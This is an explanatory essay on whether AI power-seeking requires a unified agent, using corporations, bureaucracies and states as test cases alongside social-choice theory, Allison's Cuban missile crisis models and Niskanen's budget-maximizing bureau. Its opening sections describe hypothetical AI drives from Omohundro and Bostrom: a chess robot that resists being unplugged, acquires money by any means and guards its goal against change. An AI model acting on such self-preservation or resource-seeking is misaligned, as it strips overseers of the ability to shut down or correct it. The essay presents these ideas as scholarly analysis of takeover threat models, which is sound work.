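# Corporations, bureaucracies and states as power-seeking systems without a single mind

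## The claim and the objection it answers

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as resources and continued existence, are useful for so many different goals that very many agents will pursue them, whatever else they are trying to do. It is one of the main reasons for thinking that advanced AI systems could be dangerous even if nobody gave them a dangerous goal. Critics reply that the claim assumes an agent something like a person, with one mind and one settled set of aims. Corporations, public agencies and states pose a problem for that reply, because they don't have minds the way a person does, yet many of them accumulate money and staff, resist attempts to close them and expand what they control.

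An organization is a lasting arrangement of people, roles, rules and assets that acts under one name. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including outcomes that others resist.

### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

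Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) works through it step by step. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get money, which buys chess books, tutors and computing time, and nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank. If an engineer made it care about checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. Self-protection and greed follow from the chess goal and some plain facts about what winning takes, without anyone having programmed them in.

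The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. If an agent's goal lies in the future, it has a reason to survive even if it puts no value on its own survival, because it can help bring the goal about if it is still around.

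People tend to forget that Bostrom also put limits on the thesis. Agents that have no easy way to get resources, or that compete with others of similar strength, may find that accumulating more is not worthwhile. Most firms and states are in this position, so the thesis is compatible with a good deal of restraint on their part.

### The objection

Some of the early writing invites the complaint that all this is psychology borrowed from people. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, Omohundro summed up his robot as a human sociopath obsessed with chess. Bostrom has a decent answer to this version of the complaint. He opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines, and his examples are an AI that counts grains of sand and one that calculates digits of pi. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of inner tug people feel. Most people file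 a tax return, which helps with nearly everything else they want to do, but nobody would say they have a drive to file it.

The part about unity is harder to answer. Omohundro's argument relies on expected utility theory, economists' account of rational choice, in which an agent rates how desirable each outcome is with a number and picks the action with the best average result. An agent that cannot be described this way can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. Competitors find such loops and make money from them. Omohundro thought an AI system able to redesign itself would remove even the loops that nobody had yet found.

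*AI prediction case study 5*, a critical analysis of this argument, objects that the theorem shows only what an inconsistent agent stands to lose, not that an AI system will be driven to become consistent. Consistency also has drawbacks, including the computation it requires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to vindicate part of the convergence claim but still calls expected utility maximization "undeniably a substantive assumption". He doubts that optimization must weed out everything else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that many existing arguments treat artificial agents as well modelled by pursuing and optimizing goals, and that this may not be obvious.

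The point is only a passing caveat in these last two papers, but it can be developed into a serious objection. The objection is that only a unified agent sticks to a plan long enough to gain power, that if a system lacks unity its parts will work against each other, and that nobody has shown that AI systems will be unified enough.

### Three things that "unity" can mean

The objection is ambiguous because "unified" has at least three meanings. A system may have one mind, a single centre of thought and experience. It may have one consistent ranking of outcomes, so that its choices fit a single order from better to worse without loops. Or it may have one point of decision, a person, office or procedure whose choice settles what the whole system does. A system can easily be unified in one of these senses but not another. The traveller circling between Memphis and Chicago has one mind but no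 consistent ranking. A kingdom under a fickle absolute monarch has one point of decision, but it lacks both a single mind and a consistent ranking.

No corporation, agency or state has one mind. Beyond that they differ, and the differences matter for how much each can prove.

A corporation's board and chief executive usually have the final say over its decisions, at least on paper. Profit also gives its departments a common measure of success. It is debatable whether a corporation's choices fit a single ranking of preferences, so it would be rash to say that they plainly don't.

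A public agency has a head, but the legislature, the courts and the president or minister can all overrule that person. An agency's goals are often less clearly ranked than a company's, because the law sets several purposes without specifying how to trade them off. The United States Forest Service, for example, has to manage the same land for timber, grazing, water, wildlife and recreation.

States are the clearest case of this lack of unity. For decades the American government propped up the price of tobacco for growers while warning the public against smoking, which is hard to fit into one ranking of outcomes. Where a constitution divides power among a legislature, an executive and courts, the state also has no single point of decision. A constitutional state therefore lacks unity in all three senses, though the first is the only one a dictatorship is certain to lack.

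### The argument from organizations

Put in premises, the argument runs:

1. If a system must have unity in order to gather resources, resist shutdown and extend its control, then no system without unity does these things with any regularity.
2. Some corporations, agencies and states lack unity.
3. Some of those same organizations do gather resources, resist shutdown and extend their control with regularity, and they do so because of how they work.
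4. So a system need not have unity in order to do these things.

This argument offers only a counterexample to a claim of necessity, so it need not show that most organizations succeed or that disunity helps them. The last clause of the third premise excludes cases of luck, such as a ministry whose budget doubled because of a clerical error.

The argument's strength depends on what "unity" means. If it means "one mind", the second premise is close to trivial and the conclusion adds little, because Bostrom never required a human-like mind. He even imagined populations of software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they would be better distinguished by their goals than by their bodies or personalities. If it means "one consistent ranking", the conclusion would be significant, and the evidence has to come mainly from agencies and states. If it means "one point of decision",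 a critic can dismiss most companies and all dictatorships as examples, because they have one.

There are three ways to resist the argument. One is to deny that organizations reliably gain power. Plenty of firms stay small and then fail, and governments do close agencies. The argument requires only that some organizations succeed, so a high failure rate does not directly refute it. But those successes may be due to chance. Among millions of organizations, a few will grow enormous even if nothing about them made growth likely, and those are the ones everybody has heard of.

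Another reply is that organizations do gain power, but only because their human members want things. Officials want promotion, managers want bigger departments, and founders want to be rich. Each of these people has a mind and more or less steady aims, so the unity the critic asked for exists in the individual members. This is probably the most troublesome reply for anyone who wants to draw lessons about machines, because an AI system has no staff with careers to look after. But it changes the objection, which was originally that the *whole* must be unified. If goal-directed parts are enough, an AI system built out of such parts could gain power even while those parts pursue conflicting goals. Omohundro touched on this when he said that conflict between "two or more local rationalities" often makes a collective agent irrational as a whole. He was describing a defect that competition and self-improvement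 would tend to repair, whereas the argument from organizations is that some collectives gain a great deal of power without repairing it.

The remaining reply denies the second premise. It holds that organizations are unified in the sense that matters, because their budgets, chains of command and legal personality play the role that a mind plays in a person. That may be right, but it sets a much lower standard for unity. If a budget and a chain of command are enough, an AI system with a task list and a scheduler may be unified too, and the objection is no longer much reassurance about AI.

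### How much power

"Seeking power" can mean anything from asking for a raise to conquering the world. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the case for AI catastrophe, distinguishes three claims that statements of instrumental convergence usually conflate.

Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. A cancer charity, a brewery and a coastguard have very different goals, but each could do more of its work with twice the money. The claim alone does not imply anything about what any of them will do. For an organization without a single ranking of outcomes, "its goal" has to mean something like the purpose in its charter or statute.

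Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. The coastguard asks the treasury for more ships, and the brewery buys a smaller brewery. In an extreme case, the East India Company began as a group of spice merchants and ended up with an army and control of much of India's government. Thorstad says this claim needs its own argument. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Organizations also sometimes forgo useful resources. Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the American businessman Chuck Feeney, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, as Feeney had intended, though a permanent endowment could have let it keep funding the same causes.

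Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. An organization would fit this description if, for example, it were a state that set out to rule the whole world permanently and leave everyone outside its leadership without a say. Nazi Germany's plans for Eastern Europe, which involved the expulsion, enslavement or death of tens of millions of people, came nearer to this than the aims of almost any other state, but even they concerned one region. A single such state would also be far from a wide range of agents. Thorstad argues that neither the informal case for AI danger nor the published theorems about power-seeking establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Organizations do not establish it either. They can support Goal Pursuit in agents without a single mind, but only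 to a degree that has so far stopped well short of disempowering everyone.

### Does it carry over to AI?

If the argument succeeds, it shows that power-seeking does not require unity. This removes an objection but gives no positive reason to expect any particular AI system to seek power. That would require showing that whatever makes organizations grow also operates in AI systems. It may not, since much of an organization's drive to grow could come from its staff. AI systems may also lack some of the restraints on organizations, such as the possibility that workers will strike. The counterexample would be unnecessary if AI systems turned out to be more unified than any ministry, but present systems leave this unclear. Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that people can embed them in larger systems that make and carry out plans.

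The comparison is much older than the dispute about AI. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by calling the state an artificial man, with sovereignty for its soul, officials for its joints, wealth for its strength and civil war for its death. He held that a crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for it, and that the unity belongs to the representative, not the crowd. Hobbes would have sided with those who say that organizations are unified in the sense that matters, but he would have added that losing this unity can destroy them.

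In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the same warning to armies, bureaus and corporations as to decision-making machines. He wrote that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that the raw material is flesh and blood.

In December 2017, two science fiction writers compared corporations to AI and drew nearly opposite conclusions. Charles Stross, in the talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, described corporations as old, very slow AIs and used their history as a guide to what faster AIs would do. Ted Chiang, in the essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, thought that the story of an AI wrecking the world in pursuit of a trivial goal really described technology companies, and that it came from executives who could not imagine an intelligence that behaved differently from their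 own firms. For Chiang, the resemblance was a reason to worry about companies and to take the AI story less seriously. The researcher Katja Grace has also taken the comparison in this direction.

The fullest treatment is by the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman, who gave a talk at a machine-learning conference, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), and later wrote a book, *The Handover* (2023). According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he argues that from the seventeenth century on, people combined themselves into machine-like "artificial persons" that can pursue projects longer than a human life and make decisions too difficult for any individual. A largely hostile review in the New Statesman (2023) reports his inference that because humanity already lives among artificial versions of itself, its record with them helps to predict how it will respond to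 superintelligent machines. This inference is mainly about people. It differs from the one about motives, and it could hold even if AI systems turned out to want nothing. Runciman also qualifies the comparison, writing in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews that states and corporations are "both like and unlike AIs and other kinds of artificial agents".

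## How organizations decide without a single mind

In most organizations, many people take part in an important decision. Someone notices a problem, a department draws up options, a board or a minister picks one, and other people carry it out. Unity can break down at any of these steps, even in a simple vote among three sensible people.

### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose a company's three directors all accept the rule that it should expand if, and only if, it needs to and has the funds. They vote like this.

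| | Is there a need? | Are there funds? | Expand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board is inconsistent even though each director is consistent. By majority it holds that there is a need, that there are funds and that the company should not expand, which breaks the rule all three directors accept. Anna and Carla see a need, and Ben and Carla think there are funds, but only Carla believes both, so she alone supports expanding.

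Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It came out of the study of courts, where several judges have to decide a case by answering several legal questions. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the legal version to work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, with forerunners in 1952 and 1922.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions separately and acts on the results, it commits itself to a sacrifice that none of its members wants.

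Pettit points out that the problem also builds up over time, because few boards vote on everything at one sitting. A board may agree in January that there is a need and in March that there are funds. When somebody proposes expansion in June, the board's earlier decisions already imply the answer, whatever the directors now think.

A board's preferences can become inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose Anna's ranking, from best to worst, is factory, dividend, debt repayment; Ben's is dividend, debt repayment, factory; and Carla's is debt repayment, factory, dividend. Then the board prefers the factory to the dividend, the dividend to debt repayment, and debt repayment to the factory, each time by two votes to one.

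The board's majority preferences are circular, like those of the traveller between Memphis and Chicago, though no single director's are. Real boards rarely keep cycling through the options, because a chair puts two to a vote and then sets the winner against the third. With these directors, whichever option enters last will win, so the chair can get any of the three outcomes by choosing the order. The board then reaches a firm decision without a consistent ranking of the options.

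### Can a voting rule make a group into an agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that the right procedures can make a group consistent, and that such a group can count as an agent in its own right. According to Pettit, a group can follow its members' majority view on every issue or make sure that its views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both. He thinks many groups choose consistency.

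The simplest way to make the board's views consistent is the premise-based procedure. The directors vote only on whether there is a need and whether there are funds, and the rule then determines the decision, so the company expands. The board can instead keep its refusal to expand and reject one of the premises, for example by concluding that the company lacks the funds. Either way, the board's views are consistent but differ from the majority view on at least one question.

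According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), the premise-based procedure can be set up to guarantee consistent and complete outcomes. But *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that the procedure does not always return a single result, and that it applies only where the issues divide into premises and conclusions. A ministry weighing jobs against clean air, for example, often has no agreed premises from which the answer would follow.

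List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company arguably has all three, in its accounts and forecasts, its targets, and the staff who carry out its plans. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states well without group agency, which gives a provisional reason to think it is real. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, so long as treating it as one explains what it does.

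List also describes group agents as a special case of AI, running on social rather than electronic hardware. On this view, a constitution or a voting procedure is a kind of program that people execute. He notes two differences. First, a group cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. Second, the members' attitudes together determine the group's attitudes, even if not issue by issue, whereas the designers of an AI system only influence what it does. List was mainly interested in who should answer for the harm that companies and machines cause. If he is right, an agent does not need a single mind, though his comparison does not imply that groups or AI systems will seek power.

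Individualists, who think social explanations should come down to what particular people want and do, object that directors can manipulate the procedure. Anna opposes expansion and is about to lose under premise voting. If she votes that there is no need to expand, contrary to her real opinion, that premise fails by two votes to one and the company does not expand. The board's official view is then that there is no need, although two of the three directors think there is. This view is baffling if we treat the board as an agent with beliefs of its own, but Anna's wish to block expansion explains it.

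Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, challenge a different part of List and Pettit's argument. They deny that its formal conditions are a natural description of, or standard for, group judgements. The debate continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which sets group agency against an evolutionary account of how people learned to coordinate their intentions, and asks in its subtitle whether groups really exist.

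The individualists are probably right that Anna is the better explanation of that vote. But despite her manoeuvre, the board's positions are still consistent with each other: there is no need, there are enough funds, and there will be no expansion. The board may have to live with these positions next year, when the sales department asks for money to meet a need that the board has officially denied. Where power is concerned, this kind of consistency matters more than whether the board "really" believes anything.

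### Goals as bargains

Voting on premises requires people to agree on which questions matter. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described companies whose members don't agree on this. They treated a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and bargain over them, whereas economists usually treated it as a single decision-maker that maximizes profit. The sales department wants a wide range of products and quick delivery, the factory wants long runs of the same product, and the finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in inventory. The bargaining produces a list of targets that everyone can accept, such as a minimum level of sales and a maximum level of inventory. The list does not specify how much of one target to give up for another.

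The conflict therefore remains, and the firm copes by pursuing its goals one at a time. When customers complain about late deliveries, managers build up stock. Six months later the finance department complains about the cost of the stock, and managers reduce it again. Nobody has to decide which complaint matters more as long as the two don't come up in the same meeting. Over a year the firm may cycle between the same decisions, as the board did with its factory and its dividend, and waste money as a result.

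The political scientist Graham Allison (1968) applied these ideas to government in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He described the goals of the United States Air Force as a list of things to avoid, including a budget that failed to grow, fewer pilots and a smaller share of military spending. President Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of the total. The Air Force protested loudly, which puzzled civilians in the Defense Department. They had assumed it wanted more money, but it also wanted to avoid losing any of its share.

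### Decisions that solve no problems

In Cyert and March's model of the firm, each department at least knows what it wants. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organizations where even this is doubtful. Cohen and his co-authors called them organized anarchies. Such organizations have vague or inconsistent preferences, their members don't understand how the organization works, and people drift in and out of decisions. Universities were the main example, though Cohen and his co-authors thought that almost any organization behaves this way some of the time.

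In such places, problems, solutions, people, and occasions for making a decision arrive more or less independently. Each occasion is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A meeting to choose a new dean attracts a complaint about parking, a professor who has wanted an institute for years, and a computer system that still lacks a use. The decision depends heavily on who turned up and which other meetings were open that week.

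Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. In each period, every decision-maker puts effort into whichever available choice is closest to completion, and problems attach themselves to choices in much the same way. The organization makes a choice once the effort spent on it covers all the problems attached to it. The researchers ran 324 versions, varying the difficulty of the problems and the rules about who could work on what.

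On average, the simulated organizations left only 1.0 of their 10 choices unmade, but 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Only about 40 percent of choices solved any problem. Some of the others were made quickly, before any problem was attached to them, and others could be made because their problems had moved to a different choice. In every version, the total effort available was enough, in principle, to solve every problem. Organizations with the most extreme design, which let any problem go to any choice but gave each choice a single decision-maker, made nearly every decision but solved almost no problems.

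The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, including the strong one that people always work on the decision closest to being finished. Even so, it shows that a steady flow of decisions doesn't require a consistent set of goals. Cohen and his co-authors thought this might help explain how organizations survive "when they do not know what they are doing".

### One blockade explained three ways

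The Cuban missile crisis, which Allison studied, is a much harder case than universities for anyone who doubts that organizations act as single agents. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade of the island. A small group of men made the decision in a week, and a mistake could have led to nuclear war. A state should be most likely to decide as a single agent under these conditions.

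Allison explained the blockade with three models. The rational policy model treats the United States as a single chooser with one set of goals. Kennedy's advisers weighed six courses: doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. Diplomacy would give the Soviets time to finish the missiles, while an air strike would kill Russians and might provoke an attack on Berlin. A blockade was firm without being violent, it left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and any fighting would be at sea near Florida, where American forces were much stronger. The model therefore explains the blockade as the choice a sensible person would have made.

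The organizational process model treats government action as the output of large organizations that follow their routines. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force gave them a plan for perhaps 500 sorties, which would also hit airfields and storage depots. Its commander told the president that he could promise at most 90 percent effectiveness from a narrower strike. But the planners had never studied the narrower strike in detail, because they had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. Civilian experts found the following week that moving the missiles would take six days, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

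Routine and rivalry also affected the timing. Intelligence officials approved a flight over western Cuba on October 4, but no plane photographed the missiles until October 14. Between those dates, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the CIA and the Air Force quarrelled over whose pilots should fly.

The bureaucratic politics model explains decisions by what each senior official had at stake. A failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 had damaged Kennedy, and the Republicans had made the island their main issue in the 1962 congressional elections. His officials had spent weeks denying that there were offensive missiles there. One of them, McGeorge Bundy, did so on television on the day of the U-2 flight that photographed them. After that, it would have been very hard for these men to treat the missiles as unimportant, even if an adviser with nothing to lose might have recommended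 it. In this model, what a government does emerges from bargaining and confusion among officials, and may be something that none of them intended.

These explanations conflict less than they appear to. The rational policy model accounts quite well for Kennedy's choice among the options he was given, and the organizational process model explains why he was given those options. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) criticizes all three models, and there is a worry that anyone who knows enough about routines and rivalries can explain any outcome after the event. But the account of the air strike does not depend on the models. Kennedy made the final decision, but he chose from a list of options that the Air Force had shortened by mistake.

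### Why orders change on the way down

A decision at the top still has to reach the people who will carry it out. When it changes on the way, the reason is usually what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent because she lacks the time or skill to do it herself, and for the same reasons she can't fully check his work. The agent has his own interests and information. He would like an easier week, a bigger budget or the freedom to do things as he always has, so he bends the task towards what he prefers, as far as he expects to get away with it.

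The principal can pay for results, but then she tends to get whatever she measures. A police chief who rewards arrests, for example, gets more arrests. She can also hire inspectors, but they are agents too. In an organization with six levels, an order changes hands five times. As a crude estimate, if each handover preserves 90 percent of what the person above wanted, about 59 percent is left at the bottom. Distance makes control harder, as the East India Company's directors in London found when their employees in India disobeyed instructions and started wars.

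The blockade of Cuba may be an example. The British ambassador suggested placing it closer to the island to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy agreed and gave the order over the Navy's protests. Published accounts said the Navy complied, but Allison doubted it. The Navy boarded a freighter 180 miles northeast of Nassau, and he took that location to be on the Navy's original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He relied on a handful of ship positions and times, and admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative.

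The Navy's attitude is less in doubt. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked how it would handle a Soviet captain who refused to answer questions, the Navy's chief waved the manual of regulations at him and suggested he go back to his office.

Besides conflicting interests, vague decisions and established routines shape what an organization does. Leaders often keep a decision vague so that people who disagree can all support it, which leaves those who carry it out to guess what it means. Sometimes an organization fails to do something because it has no routine for it. In late 1941 General Douglas MacArthur ordered his heavy bombers in the Philippines moved to a safer airfield. They had not moved when the Japanese attacked, despite nine hours' warning. The army had kept reinforcing the island, which it already knew how to do.

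### The firm, the ministry and the state

Organizations can have a single person or body make the choices that reach the top, and they can be consistent over a limited range of questions. How far they achieve either depends on the kind of organization.

Founder-led firms are the most unified. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. A single controlling vote cannot produce a voting cycle, so the firm's large decisions are about as consistent as its founder. He still relies on what his managers tell him, and they may bend his instructions. Even so, such firms are too unified to be good counterexamples to the claim that power requires unity.

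A minister formally makes a ministry's decisions, but may stay for only two or three years and chooses among options that permanent officials have prepared. Even so, a ministry can push in one direction for decades. Allison thought the Air Force's constant search for new manned bombers was predictable from its pilots' training and careers and its allies in Congress, whoever was in charge. This is evidence against the claim that only a unified agent sticks to a plan long enough to gain power, because routine and promotion can also keep an organization pursuing the same goal.

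Organizations hold their course rather blindly. On December 7, 1941, the Navy at Pearl Harbor followed the same routine as the day before, despite a formal war warning and several other signals. An agent with a single plan would have been more likely to notice that the plan no longer made sense.

Between crises, the departments of a constitutional state run their own policies with only loose coordination. The state comes closest to acting as one agent in an emergency, when a few people take over a question that would normally be spread across many offices. Even in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government didn't come very close in the details. The president, the Navy, the Air Force and the CIA fought over pilots, targets and the position of the ships. But all of them were trying to get the missiles out of Cuba, so the rational policy model, which treats the state as a single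 agent, fits better at a coarser level.

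## How organizations acquire money and staff

An organization can grow without anyone planning it. Each department head asks for a bit more money and a few more people, for reasons that make sense in that department. If most of them get most of what they ask for, the organization gets bigger every year, even if nobody at the top wants it to.

C. Northcote Parkinson, a British naval historian, described how an office's staff might grow without any increase in its work in a satirical essay, *Parkinson's Law* (1955). An official, A, has too much work. He could share it with a colleague, B, but B would then become a rival for promotion, so A asks for two assistants instead. When one of them complains of overwork and gets two assistants of his own, the other has to be given two as well. Seven people now do what A used to do alone, and all of them are busy because they write to one another and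 correct one another's drafts.

Parkinson supported this with figures from the British Admiralty. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20 and the number of officers and men from 146,000 to 100,000, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. These figures illustrate his argument but don't prove it. He chose the department and the two dates himself, and a navy with submarines and aircraft carriers may need more office work per sailor. He could instead have chosen the Ministry of Munitions, a huge wartime department that the government abolished in 1921.

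### A bureau that maximizes its budget

The economist William Niskanen modeled public agencies, or bureaus, in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed the model in a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a bureau tries to get the largest possible total budget, because he thought salary, reputation, power and the ability to hand out jobs all rise with it. In the model, a sponsor, usually a legislature, pays the bureau one lump sum for everything it does.

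Suppose the bureau is a coastguard and Q is the number of patrols it runs. In the 1971 version, the patrols are worth aQ − bQ² to the sponsor, so each extra patrol is worth less than the one before. They cost cQ, the same amount for each patrol. With a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, the totals are:

| Patrols | Value to the sponsor | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
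| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

If a coastguard runs Q patrols, their value to its sponsor is 100Q − Q² and their cost is 60Q. The efficient number of patrols is 20, where the value added by one more patrol, 100 − 2Q, equals its cost of 60. But the head of the coastguard wants the biggest budget the sponsor will accept, and the sponsor accepts any budget that doesn't exceed the total value of the patrols. The head can therefore raise Q to 40, where total value and total cost are equal. The coastguard then has a budget of 2,400 and runs twice the efficient number of patrols.

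The last 20 patrols cost 400 more than they are worth, and this waste cancels the whole gain from the first 20. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because every patrol is carried out at the lowest possible cost.

The same algebra gives an efficient output of (a − c)/2b and a bureau output of (a − c)/b, so the bureau produces twice the efficient amount as long as the cost per patrol is constant and not too low. If a patrol cost only 30, the efficient number would be 35, and the head would stop at 50 because further patrols would reduce the total value to the sponsor. The budget would then be 2,500 for work that costs 1,500, and an auditor could find the excess. In Niskanen's 1968 example, where unit costs rise with output, the bureau produces about two-thirds more than a competitive industry would.

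### What the doubling depends on

The most important assumption is that the head can make an all-or-nothing offer. The sponsor accepts 40 patrols because its only alternative is to have no coastguard. If it could fall back on 10 patrols at cost, it would have a net gain of 300 and would refuse any offer above 30 patrols. If it could order 20 at cost, the head could not get more.

The sponsor also has to be ignorant of costs. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman describes a strategy in which the bureau finds the largest output worth slightly more than its cost, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. A legislature that knew 20 patrols cost 1,200 would ask for 20 rather than the larger number.

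A bureau also benefits from being paid in one lump sum. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, showed that without this advantage a bureau may produce only as much as a private industry, or less. Suppose the coastguard has to set a price per patrol and let the sponsor choose the number. At a price of 60, the sponsor orders 20 patrols and pays 1,200. A higher price would bring in less money, and a lower one wouldn't cover costs. The coastguard is now the right size, even though its head wants a large budget as much as before.

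Miller and Moe reached a similar result in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* by examining the range of bargains a bureau and a legislature might strike. They found that budget-maximizing officials do not necessarily cause too much output, and they traced the growth of government mainly to the legislature. The US Congress has more control than the sponsor in Niskanen's model. It sets an amount for salaries and expenses and limits the number of full-time positions (Johnson and Libecap 1994, *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*).

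The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger (1974) made a different criticism. They argued that the head of the coastguard would care more about his discretionary budget, the money left after necessary costs, than about his total budget. With 40 patrols, he has a budget of 2,400 but must spend all of it on patrols. His discretionary budget is largest at 20 patrols, where the sponsor would pay up to 1,600 for patrols that cost 1,200. He can spend the other 400 on extra staff, better offices or an easier life, so the coastguard is the right size but costs more than necessary.

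Niskanen accepted the point in a 1975 article. In *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* (1990), Wyckoff argued that discretionary money becomes more attractive as a country gets richer, because it is a small part of the total and the sponsor tolerates increases in it more easily. He noted that raising the pay of America's top military officers by ten percent is much easier than raising the Pentagon's budget by ten percent. His proof assumes that officials don't develop a stronger taste for large budgets as their opportunities grow.

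The 400 can be spent on many things, while the larger budget can be spent only on patrols. An agency's budget can therefore overstate its head's power.

### Do officials want bigger budgets?

The evidence for Niskanen's hypothesis that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets is fairly weak. The political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected studies of the question in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). According to Johnson and Libecap, Blais and Dion found only limited support for the hypothesis, partly because officials often gain little from a larger budget.

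Studies of spending also cast doubt on the model. An official who wants the largest budget should stop expanding output before the total budget starts to shrink, which happens when the price the sponsor will pay falls faster than output rises. Conybeare cites a survey of 19 estimates of how public output responds to price, only 6 of which were consistent with this prediction. Most of the 19 came from local government, where sponsors know more about costs and are more closely involved in budget decisions, so the survey may be weak evidence about large national agencies.

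Officials' own opinions don't fit the model well either. In 1996 and 1997, a researcher named Dolan surveyed and interviewed members of the American public and senior federal executives, and found that the executives generally favoured less spending than the public did (Government Executive, 2002). Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, all areas their department handled, and thought public schools deserved an increase more than those areas did. Officials who gave these answers to a researcher might still fight hard for money in a real budget round.

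The link between an agency's growth and its employees' pay varies from country to country. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found no significant positive relationship between the two in a random sample of American federal white-collar workers. In their later work, an agency had to more than double in size for its senior staff to earn 3.3 percent more than they would have in an agency that didn't grow. Salaries were about 1 percent higher in agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees than in those with over 100,000. A national pay scale and legal caps on top salaries explain most of these findings.

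In some public services, officials who run larger organizations are paid more. Boyle and Rademaker (2016), in *Are bureaucrats really paid like bureaucrats?*, studied a sample of senior public servants and concluded that their employers, on average, rewarded them for expanding their organizations. They couldn't rule out that the extra pay was for harder jobs or better services. In New Zealand, the State Services Commission's *Senior Pay Report 2019* shows a clear relationship between the size of a chief executive's job and the pay. The NZ Herald linked one health chief's higher pay to her move from a district board to a national body with more than 80,000 staff. She got the bigger job by changing employers, so pay that rises with size can give ambitious officials a reason to move to a large organization as well as to enlarge a small one.

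The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed a rival model in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He argued that senior officials care most about interesting, high-status work close to ministers, and will accept a smaller budget if it lets them hand routine work to others. He called this bureau-shaping. The model seemed to explain why British officials had cooperated when the government moved much of their work into separate "Next Steps" agencies after 1988.

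Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested two models of officials' motives using interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials. They thought Dunleavy's model, in which senior officials prefer policy work to management, was flawed but better than Niskanen's, in which officials seek bigger budgets. Against Dunleavy's model, they found that politicians had played the main part in creating the agencies, that some officials enjoyed management, and that the reforms had left senior officials with more of it to do. The interviewees may have misremembered or flattered themselves, but neither money nor policy work seems to be the one thing that all senior officials want.

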